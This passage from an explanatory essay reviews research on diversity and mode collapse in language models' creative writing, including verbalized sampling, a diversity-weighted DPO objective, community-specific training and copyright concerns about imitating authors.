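For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several jokes at once. Mentioning probabilities in the request seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from doing so on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for a list and 87.2% when the request also mentioned probabilities.

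Verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, as scored by a model judge. Larger models lost less quality and gained more variety. Model size may therefore explain why asking for unlikely stories made no difference to the small Zephyr model in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that the method produces one-sentence snippets instead of full stories unless the prompt specifies a length.

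The most informative test of cause compares successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for diversity. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. Both methods were used on the same versions of the model, so post-training had made much of the missing variety unlikely to appear in reply to an ordinary request, rather than erasing all of it.

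The chat format itself may help trigger the narrow default. Chatbots receive each message wrapped in markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers made stories more alike, even at high temperatures.

### Training that rewards difference

Developers can also build variety into the training itself. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) so that a model learns more from unusual good stories than from typical ones. For each pair of a preferred story y_w and a rejected story y_l, training minimises

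$$-\,\delta_w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here σ turns a gap in scores into a probability, and the weight δ_w is the only difference from ordinary DPO. The weight depends on the preferred story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. It is calculated by subtracting the smallest average distance for that prompt, then rescaling so that the weights average 1. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 get weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair in which the oddest story is preferred therefore counts four times as much in training as one in which a middling story is preferred, and a pair in which the most typical story is preferred doesn't count at all.

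Chung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where many people answer the same prompt and upvotes show which stories readers liked. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o's answers were nearly all about a new king or manager who doubts himself while a loved one reassures him. The Llama model's answers included a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and a child whose family hunts sea spirits. The sea spirits have no obvious connection to the prompt, so some of the extra variety may come from stories that don't follow the prompt.

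In a blind evaluation, judges always found this model's sets of four stories more varied than GPT-4o's, and thought it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Compared with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, it was more varied in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, with no significant difference in quality. The judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so the results are weak evidence about the prose. They weren't told which model had written which set, but story details such as a bear prince may have given them a clue.

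Even without the new weights, the models that Chung and colleagues trained on Reddit stories wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest this is because the training data included a range of human answers to each prompt. Telling GPT-4o to write something very different from its previous stories didn't close the gap. The choice of data may therefore matter as much as the training formula. This fits the earlier evidence that sample answers from one or two models can make a new model's stories less varied.

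Training a model without sample answers isn't enough to make its stories both varied and good. Karouzos and colleagues tested a version of Olmo 3 called RL-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing. Its stories were about as varied as the base model's, but beat them only about half the time.

More recent methods change other parts of training. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a set of answers jointly for quality and differences in meaning. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pre-training on creative writing before any reinforcement learning for diversity. It then changes the model's parameters by an amount chosen to restore its ability to follow instructions without losing the added variety. *Annotations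 Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* adds descriptive labels to the pre-training text and tries to preserve the variety of those labels later in training. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning reduces variety more in larger models, so success with an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a large chatbot.

These methods may also miss kinds of sameness that embeddings don't measure well. For example, a hundred stories could have different heroes and settings but all move from loss to hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the way stories open and the way their emotions rise and fall became more uniform, even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

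### Training on a community's text

More variety doesn't settle whose taste a model should have. After hearing comedians complain about censorship, Mirowski and colleagues proposed aligning models with particular communities. Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a community's taste. Training GPT-4o on votes by readers of *The New Yorker* brought its choice of captions to about the level of human experts, and Chung and colleagues' models learned from the votes of one Reddit forum.

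But votes and text come from whoever takes part, and a few heavy users can dominate, as they did in the WildChat logs. Even readers sampled fairly may not share a taste. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study barely agreed about the quality of prompted passages (κ = 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement), while the experts agreed moderately (κ = 0.41). A single model for "American readers" would have to average over people who want different things, or favour one group.

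Authors may also object to having their work used to train models that imitate them. Someone who buys a novelist's e-books can train a model on them without asking the novelist, and American copyright law protects an author's expression but not a style. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use, because the imitations compete with the originals. They estimate that generating 100,000 words costs $25 to $276 before any editing, compared with $25,000 for one of their MFA writers. They think the case for fair use is stronger for a general-purpose model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge ruled for Meta but accepted that large numbers of competing AI books could harm the market for human ones. The readers in the study didn't know which passages were by AI, so the study doesn't measure how many would still choose an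 imitation if they knew.

The study suggests one compromise, which is to allow training on copyrighted books but have models refuse to imitate individual authors, except in parody. Users could get around such a refusal by rewording the request. The rule would also be hard to apply to a small community, because if three novelists wrote most of the published fiction in a language, a model trained to write in that community's style would largely imitate those three.

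A model trained to represent a community can also exaggerate the community's most recognisable features. If developers choose Norwegian stories for being typically Norwegian, they may select stories with the same fjords that models already include when asked for a "Norwegian story". Chung and colleagues' weights might help because they give more influence to well-liked stories that differ from the rest, but nobody seems to have tried them for this purpose.

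Instructions to avoid prejudice don't fully prevent it either. The instructions for *HumorGen*'s training jokes banned racism and jokes at the expense of vulnerable groups. The model trained on those jokes still mocked Ethiopians' hygiene when given a headline about Ethiopian police stations without officers.

### What a model can write and what it writes by default

A model that can imitate Margaret Atwood may still write about Elias Thorne when someone types "write a story". Verbalized sampling and style instructions change only the responses to prompts that use them. Fine-tuning on an author's books changes what a model writes by default, but only in the fine-tuned copy. Most people probably never ask for another style. Even the WildChat users, who often described their characters and plots in detail, usually left the prose style to ChatGPT.

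Suppose half of a chatbot's default stories have a lighthouse, and a clever prompt reduces this to 5%. If only 2% of users know the prompt, the share across all users falls from 50% to 49.1%. A change in training that reduced the default to 40% would add far more variety overall, though it would look much less impressive in a test.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* describes mode collapse as "model laziness" and advises people who want diverse writing to ask for unique content. Developers could spare users some of this work by having a chatbot use verbalized sampling and show one of the five stories at random, but the chatbot would then have to write five stories for every one that a user reads. Standing instructions take less computation, and OpenAI used one to keep goblins out of its coding agent's answers, but someone has to notice a habit before such an instruction can remove it.

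A less typical default could still be popular. General readers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to human ones more often than they preferred the prompted models' passages to human ones. But each fine-tuned model imitated a single author the researchers had picked, whereas a developer who changed the default would be picking a style for everyone who hadn't asked for one.
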